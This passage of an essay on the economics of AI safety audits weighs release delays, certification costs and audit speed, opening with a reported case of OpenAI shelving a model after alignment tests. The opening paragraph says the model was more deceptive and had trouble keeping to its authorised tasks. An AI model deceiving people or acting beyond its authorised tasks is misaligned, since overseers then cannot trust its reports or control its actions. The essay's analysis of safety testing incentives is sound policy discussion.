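Acting on an audit's findings can cost a firm much more than the audit itself. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

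OpenAI has not published what this cost, but a hypothetical example gives a sense of scale. If a company earns $20 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 5%, the model would bring in about $2.7 million more a day. A 30-day delay would then cost the company about $82 million in sales, many times the price of even a very thorough audit. Rivals could also win customers in the meantime, and some of those customers might not come back.

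Releasing the model could have cost the company even more if it had caused an accident or a lawsuit. But the cost of delay is immediate and certain for the company, while a harmful release may never lead to a visible accident, and if it does, other people may bear much of the damage. A company that skips the tests also has no bad results to explain to its board. Without a common rule, careful developers will therefore sometimes lose sales to careless ones, at least in the short run. This is the strongest commercial argument for making tests mandatory, and a developer can make it sincerely and still benefit from it.

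### What remains once every rival is audited

If the law requires every developer to have a certificate, the $5 million in extra sales from the earlier example disappears, because there are no uncertified rivals to take customers from. Under strict audits, the careful firm still pays $2 million to pass and the careless firm pays $8 million, so the careful firm has a $6 million cost advantage. Under lenient audits, the careless firm pays only $3 million, and the advantage shrinks to $1 million.

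A careful developer can also keep a sales advantage if audit results show more than whether a developer passed. Two developers might both meet a 1% limit on filter failures, one with a rate of 0.9% and the other with 0.1%. Customers can choose to pay more for the lower rate only if both developers publish results from the same test. They will have little reason to do so unless they bear some of the harm from failures themselves.

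Speed may be the largest lasting advantage. If one company's evaluators can find a fault, confirm the repair and clear a model for release in two weeks, while a rival's need six, the four-week lead is worth about $77 million under the earlier assumptions. The lead comes from better tests, cleaner records and people who know how to use them, so a company can't get it by hiring a lenient auditor. Rivals can catch up by hiring similar people and building similar systems, which also benefits the public.
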